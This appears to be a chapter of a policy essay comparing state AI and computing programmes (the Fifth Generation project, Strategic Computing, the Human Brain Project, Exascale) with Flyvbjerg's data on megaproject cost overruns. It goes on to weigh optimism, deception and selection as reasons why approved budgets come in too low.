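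Cooperation can be worthwhile even when it raises the total cost. Defence economists use a rule of thumb that the cost of developing a weapon jointly is the cost of developing it alone multiplied by the square root of the number of partners. With four equal partners, the total doubles, but each pays half of what it would have paid alone. The rule comes from aircraft and missiles and may not fit reactors. If it does, seven equal partners would each pay about 38 percent of the cost of building the machine alone, and a government that could not have afforded the whole machine might reasonably accept that.

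## Earlier state programmes to build advanced computers and AI

Governments that set out to build intelligent computers in the 1980s had much less to start from than the designers of the Large Hadron Collider, who had already built smaller colliders. These programmes mostly spent what their planners expected or less, unlike ordinary IT projects, which are notorious for running over budget. Many of their machines worked, but the programmes, like the Space Shuttle, usually delivered less benefit than expected.

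### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project to build computers that could reason. Japanese companies had followed American and British designs through four generations of computers, from vacuum tubes to microprocessors, and the ministry wanted Japan to design the fifth itself. It set up a research institute, ICOT, where about 100 young engineers worked. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the cost at ¥54 billion, or $417 million. That is too little to count as a megaproject, and less than the roughly $1.5 billion that IBM spent on research in 1982 alone.

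ICOT committed to logic programming, in which people write down facts and rules instead of a list of instructions, and the computer answers a question by trying to prove the answer from them. Given that Aiko is Ken's mother, that Ken is Yuki's father, and that a grandparent is a parent's parent, the computer can work out that Aiko is Yuki's grandmother without being told which steps to take. The engineers hoped that many processors could follow different lines of proof at once, so that the same style of programming could both express knowledge and make use of a parallel computer.

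The two purposes conflicted. To make their language run efficiently on many processors, the designers had each process commit to one applicable rule and never go back to try the others. This removed much of the automatic searching that had made logic attractive for AI.

ICOT built what it had set out to build. According to its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, it produced a parallel language called KL1, an operating system and a set of machines with about 1,000 processors in total. On some problems, the machines ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than a single processor. The largest model had 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

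Hardly anyone wanted to buy ICOT's special machines. Tick (1992), in *ICOT Evaluation Report*, noted that most foreign researchers considered the uncompetitive hardware the project's main failure. ICOT had tried to outperform ordinary microprocessors, which from the mid-1980s got roughly 50 percent faster each year. At that rate, a special machine that starts ten times faster loses its lead in under six years. ICOT's software ran only on its own machines, so it became obsolete with them.

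Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a New York Times story from June 1992, when the Japanese government was offering the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The newspaper observed that Japan's patience with long-term projects, usually a strength, had become a liability, because the project had kept to an approach that seemed wise in 1982 but no longer matched the industry's direction.

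The final evaluation was friendlier, partly because of who took part. Shapiro (1992), a computer scientist whose own work had influenced ICOT's choice of language, attended the evaluation workshop and jokingly described it as "psychological warfare" against the two ministry officials present. One logic-programming researcher after another praised the project and asked the officials to extend it. Shapiro agreed with the praise but conceded that ICOT's applications had shown that the approach was practical, but not its "conclusive superiority". He blamed this partly on ICOT developing the applications itself instead of leaving them to people who needed them.

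Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, argue that critics judged the project by the wrong test, because it was meant as basic research for the world, not to help Japanese industry. This is partly fair, but Shapiro's 1982 account of the goals included complete systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade, which is more than basic research. Tick, who had worked at ICOT, offers a better defence. He thought its subtler success was a generation of computer scientists who had learned to publish, debate with researchers from other companies and sometimes change employers, all of which was unusual in Japanese industry then.

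The project also frightened other governments. Britain set up the Alvey programme, which ran from 1984 to 1990 and cost about £350 million, of which industry paid some £150 million. The programme funded many joint projects between companies and universities instead of building one machine. The partners learned to work together, but the programme did not rescue the British computer industry. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the companies behind the Fifth Generation, bought 80 percent of ICL, Britain's main computer maker.

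### Strategic Computing

The American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon. DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to achieve machine intelligence, according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002). Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wanted to fund better chips, parallel computers and AI software together and then see what uses they made possible. Robert Cooper, the agency's director, thought Congress would never fund that. He insisted on specific military applications, one for each service, with target dates.

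| Application | User | Promise in the 1983 plan | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Scout 50 km across country at up to 60 km/h | Averaged 14 km/h on a road in 1987; cancelled in 1988 |
| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Advise a pilot on flying and tactics in real time | Some useful parts; cancelled before completion |
| Battle Management | Navy | Assess enemy forces and propose strikes, using some 20,000 rules | Two expert systems that the navy used for planning |

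An expert system is a program that imitates a specialist by applying rules that people have written down. The best ones in 1983 had about 2,000 rules. The planners estimated that the land vehicle's vision system would need 10 billion to 100 billion instructions a second, at least 250 times what existing computers could manage. The computer also had to be small enough to fit in the vehicle. Clinton Kelly, who oversaw the applications, asked vision researchers what schedule was reasonable. He recalled that he took their numbers and "sort of added twenty percent to them". The researchers objected, and he settled for something between their numbers and his.

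Another problem with the plan was that the vehicle's builder, Martin Marietta, was supposed to use new software and computers from the research programme, but both efforts started at about the same time. The vehicle made its first demonstration run in May 1985, and MIT did not get its contract for vision research until August. So Martin Marietta bought mostly existing components. On that first run the vehicle covered a kilometre of road in just under 18 minutes, slower than a person walks. Its programs looked for the edges of the road, but shadows, dirt tracked onto the road and the low autumn sun confused them.

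By November 1987 DARPA's self-driving vehicle could steer around plastic dustbins. The next day a review panel visited, and Takeo Kanade, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, complained that the work was "too much demo-driven". Martin Marietta was looking for whatever would get the vehicle through the next public test. The army had shown little interest in the vehicle, and DARPA cancelled it in April 1988. The navy's project went better, and Roland and Shiman give much of the credit to its users. Officers at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters tried out each version on the same data their command centre was receiving, and told the developers what to fix.

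Jack Schwartz, a mathematician who took over the computing office in 1987, thought AI lacked the basic ideas it needed and said that without them "you can't create it by a crash program". He cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987 to under $31 million in 1989, and favoured parallel computers, which were making progress. The programme's working goal gradually changed from machine intelligence to a computer that could perform a trillion operations a second.

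Speech recognition and language programs met or beat their 1983 targets, while expert systems and vision, the AI work that had looked the most promising, did worst. Roland and Shiman also repeat a claim that one logistics program helped so much in the 1991 Gulf War that it justified everything DARPA had spent on AI in the programme. They give no calculation, so the claim deserves the same caution as NASA's estimates of its spillovers.

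DARPA's treatment of the history of Strategic Computing shows how survivorship bias can arise. The agency commissioned Roland and Shiman's history of the programme, but withdrew its support after a new office director decided that a favourable book would look like a whitewash and a critical one would help DARPA's enemies. Roland finished the book anyway. He writes that DARPA's directors never mention the programme when they list the agency's successes for Congress. Anyone who learned DARPA's record from those lists would hear about the forerunner of the internet but not about Strategic Computing.

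### The Human Brain Project

In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said a computer model of the human brain was possible within ten years. He led a Swiss project that was simulating small pieces of rodent brain cell by cell. In 2013 the European Union chose his much larger Human Brain Project as one of its flagship research programmes, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years.

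Many neuroscientists thought this was premature. Biologists had mapped the wiring of a worm with 302 nerve cells in 1986, but nobody could yet simulate its behaviour convincingly. The human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells, and its wiring is largely unmapped. There was also no agreed test of success, since a simulation can contain billions of cells without doing anything a brain does.

In July 2014, after the leaders of the Human Brain Project dropped research on cognition from its core, more than 150 scientists sent an open letter to the European Commission. They criticised its narrow approach and its management, and threatened to boycott the project. About 800 people eventually signed. A mediation committee largely agreed with them in March 2015 and found that the leaders had raised unrealistic expectations. Henry Markram lost his executive role, and the project turned to building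 databases, brain atlases and computing tools for other researchers.

The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after costing about €607 million, of which the EU paid €406 million. Its researchers produced thousands of papers, a detailed atlas of the human brain and a shared online platform that continues as EBRAINS. That is a respectable result by the project's revised aims, but it failed to achieve the aim that won it the funding, which was to simulate a whole human brain. In 2015, Markram's Swiss team published a simulation of about 31,000 rat nerve cells, less than a two-millionth of the number in a human brain.

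### The Exascale Computing Project

The US Energy Department, which now runs the Genesis Mission, had a target that was much easier to define. An exascale computer performs a billion billion calculations a second, and a standard test shows whether it does. From 2016, the department's Exascale Computing Project spent $1.8 billion over about seven years on scientific programs, supporting software, and research with chip companies, so that the machines would be useful as soon as they arrived. The department bought the computers separately. One requirement was that selected scientific programs run at least 50 times faster than on the department's best earlier machines.

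Frontier, at Oak Ridge, reached exascale in May 2022, and the software project met its targets within its budget. Engineers already knew how to do most of the work. They had been linking graphics processors, chips first developed for video games, into supercomputers for years, and the main obstacle was power consumption. Designers had aimed for about 20 megawatts, and Frontier used about 21. The project bought its chips from an industry with millions of other customers, so it benefited from the kind of improvements in ordinary processors that had made ICOT's machines uncompetitive.

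Even so, there were delays. Around 2010, many engineers expected an exascale machine by 2018. A second computer, Aurora, was first planned as a smaller machine for 2018, but Intel abandoned the chip it depended on. The department redesigned it as an exascale machine for 2021, but it did not reach exascale speed until 2024.

### A wrong route or an unready field

Officials' choice of the wrong technology may partly explain the failures, most clearly in Japan, but private investors made much the same choice. American companies sold expert systems and special computers to run them, and most of these companies failed or shrank when ordinary workstations caught up. DARPA also backed several computer designs and dozens of contractors, much as Groves had backed several ways of making bomb material, and still did not get intelligent machines. Governments were slower than private investors to abandon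 failing technology. ICOT kept to its basic approach for a decade, and DARPA's support may have sheltered Thinking Machines, a maker of parallel computers that it favoured, from the market until the company filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

If the approach had been the main problem, researchers who took a different one should have succeeded at about the same time. This happened in a few areas. Speech researchers did well with statistical models that learned from recordings instead of relying on hand-written rules. Carnegie Mellon's researchers kept working on their own vehicles after the army's was cancelled, and one of them reached 62 miles an hour on a highway in the early 1990s. It used neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. Strategic Computing had discounted neural networks, but today's AI is based on them.

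But nobody came close to building general machine intelligence, or even the scout vehicle in the 1983 plan. When DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2004, none got further than 12 km. Five finished a 212 km course the next year, 12 years after the plan's final date. Putting the whole billion dollars into neural networks in 1983 would probably not have helped much. There was no web to supply text and pictures for training, and one AI chip now does hundreds of thousands of times as many calculations a second as the fastest supercomputer of 1985, though at lower precision. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, also concludes that many of the goals were premature.

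The difficulty with this explanation is that people can apply it to any failure afterwards. Kahn believed in 1983 that chips, parallel computers and AI were all ripe, and he could point to expert systems that worked, but not to evidence that they would become general if made larger. A few years later, Schwartz complained that AI's methods did not scale. Supercomputers, by contrast, had been scaling for decades before the exascale project began, and anyone could have checked this beforehand.

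AI is more mature today. Existing systems handle a wide range of tasks for a very large number of users, and they have improved fairly predictably as developers added computing power. The Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing are therefore weak evidence that a state AI project would fail because the field is immature. Such a project could still choose the wrong approach, and that risk may be greater now. ICOT fell behind processors that improved by about 50% each year, while a government that fixed its designs today would be competing with companies that replace their best models every few months.

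## What data on thousands of large projects show, and how the figures are disputed

A list of failed programmes is selective too. People remember Concorde and the Superconducting Super Collider because they failed publicly, so setting them beside Apollo may replace one distortion with another. A large database of mostly ordinary projects should give a fairer average. The best known belongs to Bent Flyvbjerg, a professor at Oxford and the IT University of Copenhagen, whose group has gathered records on more than 16,000 projects. The projects perform poorly on average, but a small share of them accounts for much of the overrun, and the cost figures leave out cancelled projects.

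### How Flyvbjerg's group measures an overrun

The group divides a project's actual cost by its estimated cost. A ratio of 1 means the project finished on budget, and 1.5 means a cost overrun of 50 percent. Under the rules in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018), both figures must be in the local currency and adjusted for inflation. The estimate is the budget at the formal decision to build, when a parliament or company board approves the project. The actual cost is the total in the accounts when the project is complete.

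They use this baseline to check whether the people who approved a project had accurate information. For the Manhattan Project, the baseline would be the $500 million that Roosevelt approved, not the lower, earlier estimates.

### The 0.5 percent

Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner summarised the now famous figures from their book *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) for the Next Big Idea Club: nearly 48 percent of big projects finish on budget, 8.5 percent finish on budget and on time, and 0.5 percent also deliver the benefits their backers promised. Gardner calls the last figure "basically a rounding error" in Mind Tools' *Transcript of clip from Dan Gardner* (2023).

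The test is strict because a project fails if it misses any one of the three targets. The Human Genome Project passes. The Large Hadron Collider fails on cost and schedule, although it found the Higgs boson, and the Manhattan Project fails only on cost. The figure therefore means that hardly any big projects go as planned, not that 99.5 percent of them are useless. That is a good reason to distrust a project's plan, but a weaker reason to reject the project.

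### The 2026 figures by type of project

In June 2026 the group published a fuller breakdown in *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), which compares the costs of 11,011 projects of 23 types in 126 countries. The table below shows ten of these types. Its last column comes from an earlier version of the same database, which *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (Budzier and Flyvbjerg, 2024) used to compare the Olympics with other projects.

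| Type | Projects | Mean cost ratio | Over budget by more than 50% | On or under budget (2023 data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% | 61% |
| Wind power | 84 | 1.12 | 7% | 45% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% | 42% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% | 29% |
| Defence | 115 | 1.52 | 20% | 49% |
| Aerospace | 97 | 1.60 | 42% | 9% |
| IT | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% | 59% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% | 3% |
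| Olympic Games | 21 | 2.57 | 76% | 0% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 25 | 3.33 | 52% | 9% |

Only 5,596 of the 11,011 projects, or 51 percent, went over budget. That is far below the nine in ten that Flyvbjerg (2014) reported for megaprojects in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, where he summed up the "iron law" as "over budget, over time, over and over again". His figure rounds up the 86 percent found in the group's original sample of 258 transport projects. In the 2023 data, 58 percent of roads and 71 percent of rail projects went over budget. Very large projects may still do worse, but nine in ten is out of date as a rate for large projects in general.

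Two types of project with similar average overruns can carry quite different risks. Aerospace projects nearly always go over budget, while most IT projects don't, but some IT projects go over by a very large amount. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, a review of the 2023 book, the 18 percent of IT projects that overran by more than half overran by 447 percent on average. Spread over all IT projects, that comes to 80 percentage points, more than the average overrun of 73 percent, so the other IT projects must have finished slightly under budget on average.

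The Olympics have never finished within budget, though two of the 23 Games with usable figures went over by only 2 percent. Budzier and Flyvbjerg suggest that the Games overrun because the opening date and the events are fixed, so the organisers can respond to problems only by spending more. A crash programme with a firm deadline is in a similar position.

Few of the 11,011 projects resemble the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Nearly half are in IT and another fifth are roads, while defence and aerospace together make up 2 percent. Many belong to private companies. Together the projects are worth $4.97 trillion, or about $450 million each on average, less than half the cost of a megaproject. Leaving out IT lowers the average overrun from 51 percent to 31 percent, so the average for "large projects" depends heavily on how many IT projects the researchers happened to find.

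### Fat tails and infinite means

A distribution has a fat tail if extreme outcomes are much more common than under a normal curve. Flyvbjerg's group describes the tail of its cost data with a Pareto distribution, which economists also use for very high incomes. Let X be a project's cost ratio and m the threshold at which the tail begins. For any x above m, the chance that a project in the tail exceeds x is

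P(X > x) = (m/x)^α

A smaller α means a fatter tail. Flyvbjerg and colleagues report an α of 2.63 for four project types they class as modular, in which builders repeat a standard unit such as a solar cell. They report 0.97 for the other 19 types.

| Share of tail projects that exceed | α = 0.97 | α = 2.63 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the threshold | 51% | 16% |
| Five times the threshold | 21% | 1.5% |
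| Ten times the threshold | 11% | 0.2% |

If the tail began at a ratio of 2, about half of the non-modular projects in it would cost more than four times their estimates. The 2026 paper does not state the threshold, but it must be above 1, so the tail leaves out some of the projects that went over budget. With a threshold of 1, an α of 0.97 would put 67 percent of the over-budget projects above a ratio of 1.5. In the group's own data, fewer than 40 percent of the non-modular projects that went over budget exceeded that ratio.

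When α is 1 or less, the distribution has an infinite theoretical mean, because larger overruns become rarer too slowly to offset their size. Each project's cost is still finite, and so is the average of any sample. The 10,399 non-modular projects have an average ratio of 1.54. But this average is unreliable as a forecast, because it can jump whenever the sample gains a new extreme case, and collecting more projects doesn't quickly fix the problem.

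In practice, funders eventually stop paying. Suppose every government gave up once a project's cost ratio reached ten times the threshold. With an α of 0.97, the average cost ratio in the tail would then be 3.4 times the threshold. It would be 5.9 times the threshold if governments gave up at 100 times, and 8.7 if they gave up at 1,000 times. The expected cost of a project in the tail therefore depends a lot on how long its backers will continue. Planners should care about this even though the infinite mean is only a property of the formula.

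A small change in α is also enough to make the mean finite instead of infinite. With an α of 1.03, the mean would be finite, but the share of tail projects exceeding twice the threshold would fall only from 51 percent to 49 percent. Distinguishing these two cases would take a very large sample.

The group's earlier study of IT projects, *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022), found a less extreme result in 4,677 projects with usable cost figures. The median ratio was 1.0 and the mean was 1.8. The tail began at a ratio of 2, with an α of 1.3 in the formula above, which makes the mean finite. (The paper prints 2.3 because it defines the exponent differently.) The estimate of α dropped below 1 only when they started the tail somewhere between 7 and 19 times the budget, so an infinite mean may fit only the projects with the largest overruns.

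Some of those worst projects were tiny. The highest ratio in the study, about 280, was for office software that was estimated at $1,500 and ended up costing $425,000. Half of the projects had estimates of $0.7 million or less. The average was not weighted by project size, so the office software counted for far more than a national programme that doubled in cost.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think that IT project costs have a fat tail because the parts of a system depend on one another. To test this, they simulated 5,000 projects, each with 300 components. An overrun in one component spread to every component that depended on it, then to their dependents, and the total costs formed a fat tail much like that of real projects. But they had given each simulated project two components with unusually many dependents, which made it likely that some projects would go badly wrong, so the simulation shows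 only that the explanation is possible.

### Modular and bespoke projects

The 2026 paper's main claim is that modular projects are much safer than bespoke ones, designed for a single place or purpose. Solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines, the four modular types, overran by 12 percent on average, compared with 54 percent for everything else. Flyvbjerg and colleagues suggest that data centres are modular too, but have no figures for them.

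This comparison is weaker than it looks. There is no accepted measure of modularity, so they ranked the 23 types by average overrun, noticed that the best ones looked modular, and classed the top four as modular. A group chosen this way was bound to come out ahead. Roads, with an average overrun of 15 percent, went into the other group, although pipelines did hardly any better at 14 percent. Much of the gap also comes from IT, without which the non-modular average falls from 54 to 33 percent. They also argue that modularity explains China's industrial success, but only 141 of their projects were Chinese.

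The idea is still plausible, since people usually get better at building something when they repeat it, and France's early batches of identical reactors are consistent with it. But the data do not show how much of the difference in overruns comes from modularity and how much comes from solar farms being simpler than reactors.

### Whether the benefits arrive

*The Cost-Benefit Fallacy* (Flyvbjerg and Bester, 2021) uses data on 2,062 public investments, including roads, railways and dams. Only 786 of them had benefit figures, and 327 had figures for both costs and benefits. On average, the projects delivered 94 percent of the forecast benefits. Roads, which made up two-thirds of the cases, delivered 96 percent, while rail projects attracted only 66 percent of the passengers forecast.

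A cost overrun combined with a benefit shortfall can make a project that looked worthwhile return less than it cost. The average rail project cost 1.40 times its estimate. If planners expected a rail project to return $1.50 for every dollar spent, an average overrun and an average shortfall would cut that to about 71 cents. Extra benefits sometimes make up for the extra cost, as with Denmark's Great Belt road bridge, which cost 45 percent more than planned but brought 90 percent more benefit. In about 80 percent of cases, though, they did not.

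They mostly measured benefits in a project's first year of operation, because later figures are rare. The first year is a reasonable test of a road but would be a poor test of a research project. The Large Hadron Collider, for example, spent nearly all of its first year under repair.

The shortage of benefit data also affects the 0.5 percent figure. If the same share of the group's 16,000 projects had figures for both costs and benefits, 0.5 percent would be about a dozen projects.

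### The dispute over baselines and sampling

The harshest criticism came from two construction researchers, Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018). *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era* compared the conclusions of the group's original 2002 study of transport projects to fake news. It said that measuring overruns from the budget at the decision to build "may lead to inflated cost overruns". The two researchers preferred the budget at the time of the contract, which comes later and is usually higher.

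They have a point, because projects change between approval and contract. Suppose a council approves a two-lane road for $100 million, then decides on four lanes and signs a contract for $160 million. If the road costs $168 million, the overrun is 68 percent against the approved budget and 5 percent against the contract price. The 68 percent figure makes the builders look incompetent, although most of the increase paid for a bigger road.

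In their 2018 reply, Flyvbjerg and colleagues agreed that the contract is the right baseline for judging a contractor. But they wanted to judge the information politicians had when they approved a project, and the contract budget did not exist yet. This reasoning is sound, and it makes their baseline more useful for anyone deciding whether to start an AI programme. It also means that the overrun is not a measure of waste.

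Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that the sample was too small, calculating that it should have contained 383 projects instead of 258. A pollster needs a sample of roughly 383 for a margin of error of five percentage points. With 258 the margin is about six, so the difference hardly matters. A more serious problem is that the sample was not random. Flyvbjerg's group included every project for which it could find reliable records, and it had conceded in 2002 that the sample was probably not representative.

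The group thinks that large projects in general do worse than those in its sample, because well-run organisations keep better records and managers of failed projects have reason to hide theirs. This is probably true of companies. The researchers asked 367 firms for data for the IT study, and 29 agreed. But they also use auditors' reports, and auditors may well prefer to look at projects in trouble, which would push the averages up. Outsiders can't easily check the data, because many owners share it only on condition that it stays confidential.

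The reply's strongest points concerned the critics' own evidence. Love had earlier studied 58 Australian transport projects and found that 55 went over budget, even when overruns were measured from the contract. The critics had also cited an Australian think tank, the Grattan Institute, which reported that most projects finished close to their announced cost. But the institute had no early cost figures for 68 percent of its projects and had assumed that those projects had no early overruns.

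Both sides published again in 2019. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, dismissed the evidence behind the group's explanation of overruns as "methodological artifacts". Love, Sing and colleagues (2019), in *The cost performance of transportation projects*, more usefully presented their own data on about $14 billion of transport projects run by one public authority in Hong Kong. They found that 47 percent of the projects deviated from their approved budgets, and that planners had overestimated some costs and underestimated others. This shows that a competent authority can avoid routine overruns, but it is little evidence of how common such authorities are.

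### Sweden, where costs rise before the go-ahead

Better evidence on baselines comes from Sweden. In *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects*, Eliasson (2024) followed every road and rail project that entered the national investment plans from 2010 onwards and appeared in at least two of them. The government revises its plan every four years, and each project must pass three decision points before construction starts. Eliasson tracked projects from the first plan they appeared in, whether or not they had finished, which avoided much of the bias that comes from choosing cases afterwards.

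On average, estimates rose by almost 60 percent between a project's first appearance in the plan and when it was ready to start. From the go-ahead to completion, costs rose by only about 7 percent more. In a separate set of 276 finished projects, the final cost was on average 4 percent above the go-ahead estimate, and the median overrun was 1 percent.

Half of the projects had early increases of 20 percent or less, and some had decreases. As in the IT data, the most common result was close to no change, and a minority with very large increases raised the average.

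Swedish projects end up costing roughly 70 percent more than their first plans estimated, but they show almost no overrun against the estimates made when construction is formally approved. Eliasson argues that the real decision is made at the first plan, because the government hardly ever drops a project after that. By the time of formal approval, the estimate is accurate but nobody is likely to act on it. Flyvbjerg's group had noted the same difficulty in its 2018 reply, which said that the real decision often comes well before the formal one and that overruns measured from the real decision are larger.

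Eliasson works partly for the Swedish Transport Administration, which makes these estimates, but his findings are unfavorable to it. If anything, his method understates the increase in what taxpayers paid, because he adjusted costs with an index of construction prices, which rose about 22 percent more than general prices between the 2010 and 2022 plans.

His results explain much of the disagreement between Flyvbjerg and his critics. A later baseline does give smaller overruns, as Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui say, but in Sweden this is because the estimates have already risen by then, so changing the baseline would not save money. A government estimating the cost of a large AI programme should look at how far estimates rise from the first announcement, since politicians may find it hard to withdraw after that.

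### The missing cancelled projects

Flyvbjerg's group records a project's actual cost at completion, so its comparison omits cancelled projects. In the 2022 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues say that they left out terminated IT projects because organisations seldom keep final figures for them, and that including them would have made the results worse. The 2026 paper measures costs from the investment decision until a project goes into service, which also excludes cancelled projects.

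The statistics that people use to correct for survivorship bias are themselves subject to it. The database can include Apollo, Concorde and the Space Shuttle, but not cancelled projects such as the Superconducting Super Collider, the Clinch River reactor, Constellation and the Soviet Moon rocket.

Suppose a country starts 100 projects. Eighty finish, at an average of 1.3 times their estimated cost. The government cancels the other 20 when their expected cost reaches 2.5 times the estimate. The average overrun among the finished projects is 30 percent. If the government had finished all 100 at those costs, the average would have been 54 percent.

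Researchers could not fix this just by adding cancelled projects to the table. Congress stopped the Superconducting Super Collider after spending about $2 billion of an estimated $5.9 billion, so the table would show it as 66 percent under budget. Cancellations need their own column, as in Hymans's list of nuclear weapons programmes. Researchers would then have to judge whether each cancellation was a failure or, as with the American supersonic airliner, a sensible decision.

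The omission probably matters little for roads. When the Swedish government revises its plan, it usually drops fewer than five projects and often none. The omission matters much more for new technology, where governments give up more often. Leaders abandoned six of the 17 nuclear weapons projects that Hymans counted. The cost data are therefore likely to be least complete for the projects most like a national AI programme.

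Even a finished project can cost less than planned and still fail. The Human Brain Project cost much less than planned but never simulated a human brain. The defence ratio of 1.52 also measures only cost. A government can use it to correct the budget of a military project that it expects to finish, but not to estimate the chance that the project will work.

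## Why approved budgets are too low: optimism, deception or selection

If planners made only honest, random mistakes, and governments approved projects without regard to cost, overestimates would be about as common as underestimates. But in Flyvbjerg's original sample of transport projects, 86 percent cost more than their estimates. Planners may be too optimistic, or promoters may lie to win approval. Governments may also favor projects whose estimates happen to be too low, or enlarge projects after approving them. All of this can happen at once, but the remedy for honest optimism would do little to stop promoters from lying.

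### The planning fallacy

Optimism bias is an unintended tendency to expect lower costs, shorter schedules and larger benefits than experience supports. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a common form of it called the planning fallacy. People forecast a job by imagining its steps and neglect how long similar jobs have taken. The whole plan is much less likely to go well than any single step. If a project has ten independent steps, each with a 90 percent chance of going to plan, the chance that all ten do is 35 percent.

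In a 1994 study by the psychologist Roger Buehler and his colleagues, students who were finishing their theses expected to need 34 days on average and took 56. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days.

In *Survival of the Un-fittest*, Flyvbjerg (2009) objects that most such experiments involve simple tasks and amateurs, whereas professional forecasters should learn from experience. An experience of Kahneman's suggests otherwise. In the 1970s he joined a team writing a school textbook in Israel, and everyone on it guessed that the work would take about two years. Kahneman then asked one member, the curriculum expert Seymour Fox, how similar teams had done. Fox recalled that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He had known this when he made his own guess but hadn't used it,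 and he had nobody to deceive. The team carried on and took eight years.

### The argument that planners lie

Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately understating costs or overstating benefits to get a project approved. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, arrived at this explanation by eliminating others. Random error would not produce low estimates so consistently. Poor methods would have improved with practice, but they found no trend in underestimation across 111 projects that governments approved between 1910 and 1998. Optimism could produce low estimates, but they did not believe that a whole profession could delude itself for 70 years. Promoters gained a lot from a low estimate and rarely suffered for it. They concluded that lying fitted the data best, but conceded that they had not conclusively proved it.

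Their argument by elimination works only if it considers every alternative, and it left out selection. The lack of a trend is also weak evidence, because projects vary so much that a moderate improvement could easily go undetected in a sample of 111. In the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003, Kahneman and his colleague Dan Lovallo disputed the claim about learning, saying there were several reasons to doubt that experts learn from their own and others' mistakes.

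Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, reports that he and Kahneman later discussed the question and both changed their views, agreeing that both biases operate. He expects optimism to dominate in small projects and deception in large ones, where politicians and executives badly want a particular answer. This is sensible, but he presents it as a proposition and has not measured how much each bias contributes.

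### What planners have admitted

The best direct evidence of deception comes from Martin Wachs, an American planning scholar who interviewed people involved in forecasting for urban transit. Many told him they had "cooked" their figures to satisfy superiors. One planner had repeatedly lowered the projected costs and raised the projected passenger numbers for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished line did badly, the politician blamed his staff's forecasts.

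Flyvbjerg and others heard similar accounts in interviews published in 2004. One planner said planners often knew a budget was too low, but that local politicians "know that high costs reduce the chances of national funding". A consultant told Flyvbjerg he had once asked an engineer why estimates were always low, and the engineer replied, "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

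These admissions prove that some planners lie, but not how many, because the interviewees were few and not randomly chosen, and the engineer's remark is second-hand. Wachs called the abuse "nearly universal" but acknowledged that most of his evidence was circumstantial. He had also supervised Flyvbjerg as a doctoral student, so the later interviews were not an entirely independent check.

In *Rethinking the Study of Cost Overruns*, Andalib and Mills describe a Norwegian study of the Oslo Opera House. The first estimate for the building left out the new roads it required, which became a separate project that cost more than the opera house. The study also found that when one body paid for a project and another received it, the recipient often understated the costs or overstated the benefits.

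Incentives don't always favour a low figure. James Webb priced Apollo high so that he would not have to keep asking Congress for more money. The Swedish Transport Administration's total budget does not depend on its estimates for individual projects, so Eliasson, who works there, sees no reason for it to understate them. Yet early Swedish estimates rise by almost 60 percent on average before construction. Local politicians and companies may mislead the agency, and the government sometimes orders it to include a project before anyone has assessed the costs properly.

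### How honest estimates can produce overruns

Suppose a government considers 100 projects, each of which would cost 100 to build. Its planners are honest but imprecise, and they estimate half of the projects at 80 and half at 120, so the average estimate is correct. The government approves only projects with estimates below 100. It therefore builds the 50 that the planners put at 80, and every one of them overruns by 25 percent. The other 50 would have cost 17 percent less than their estimates, but the government never builds them, so their actual costs remain unknown.

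Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and pays too much. It is closely related to survivorship bias, because the rejected projects that would balance the average are invisible. Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, proved that it occurs whenever uncertain forecasts influence which projects a government chooses, even if other factors also affect the choice.

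They also proved that a stricter test makes the disappointment worse. Suppose those identical projects each actually cost 100, and the planners' estimates are spread evenly over 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140. A government that accepts every project estimated at 100 or less will spend 25 percent more than planned, while one that accepts only the projects estimated at 60 will spend 67 percent more.

To see how large the effect might be, they took 461 road and rail projects that had competed for places in a Swedish investment plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added unbiased random errors, and selected the 100 projects that then appeared to offer the most benefit for their cost. When the errors had a standard deviation of 30 percent, the chosen projects overran by about 15 percent on average. When the standard deviation was 50 percent, the average overrun was about 30 percent.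 Earlier studies of real projects had found average overruns between zero and 50 percent, so selection alone could produce most of them.

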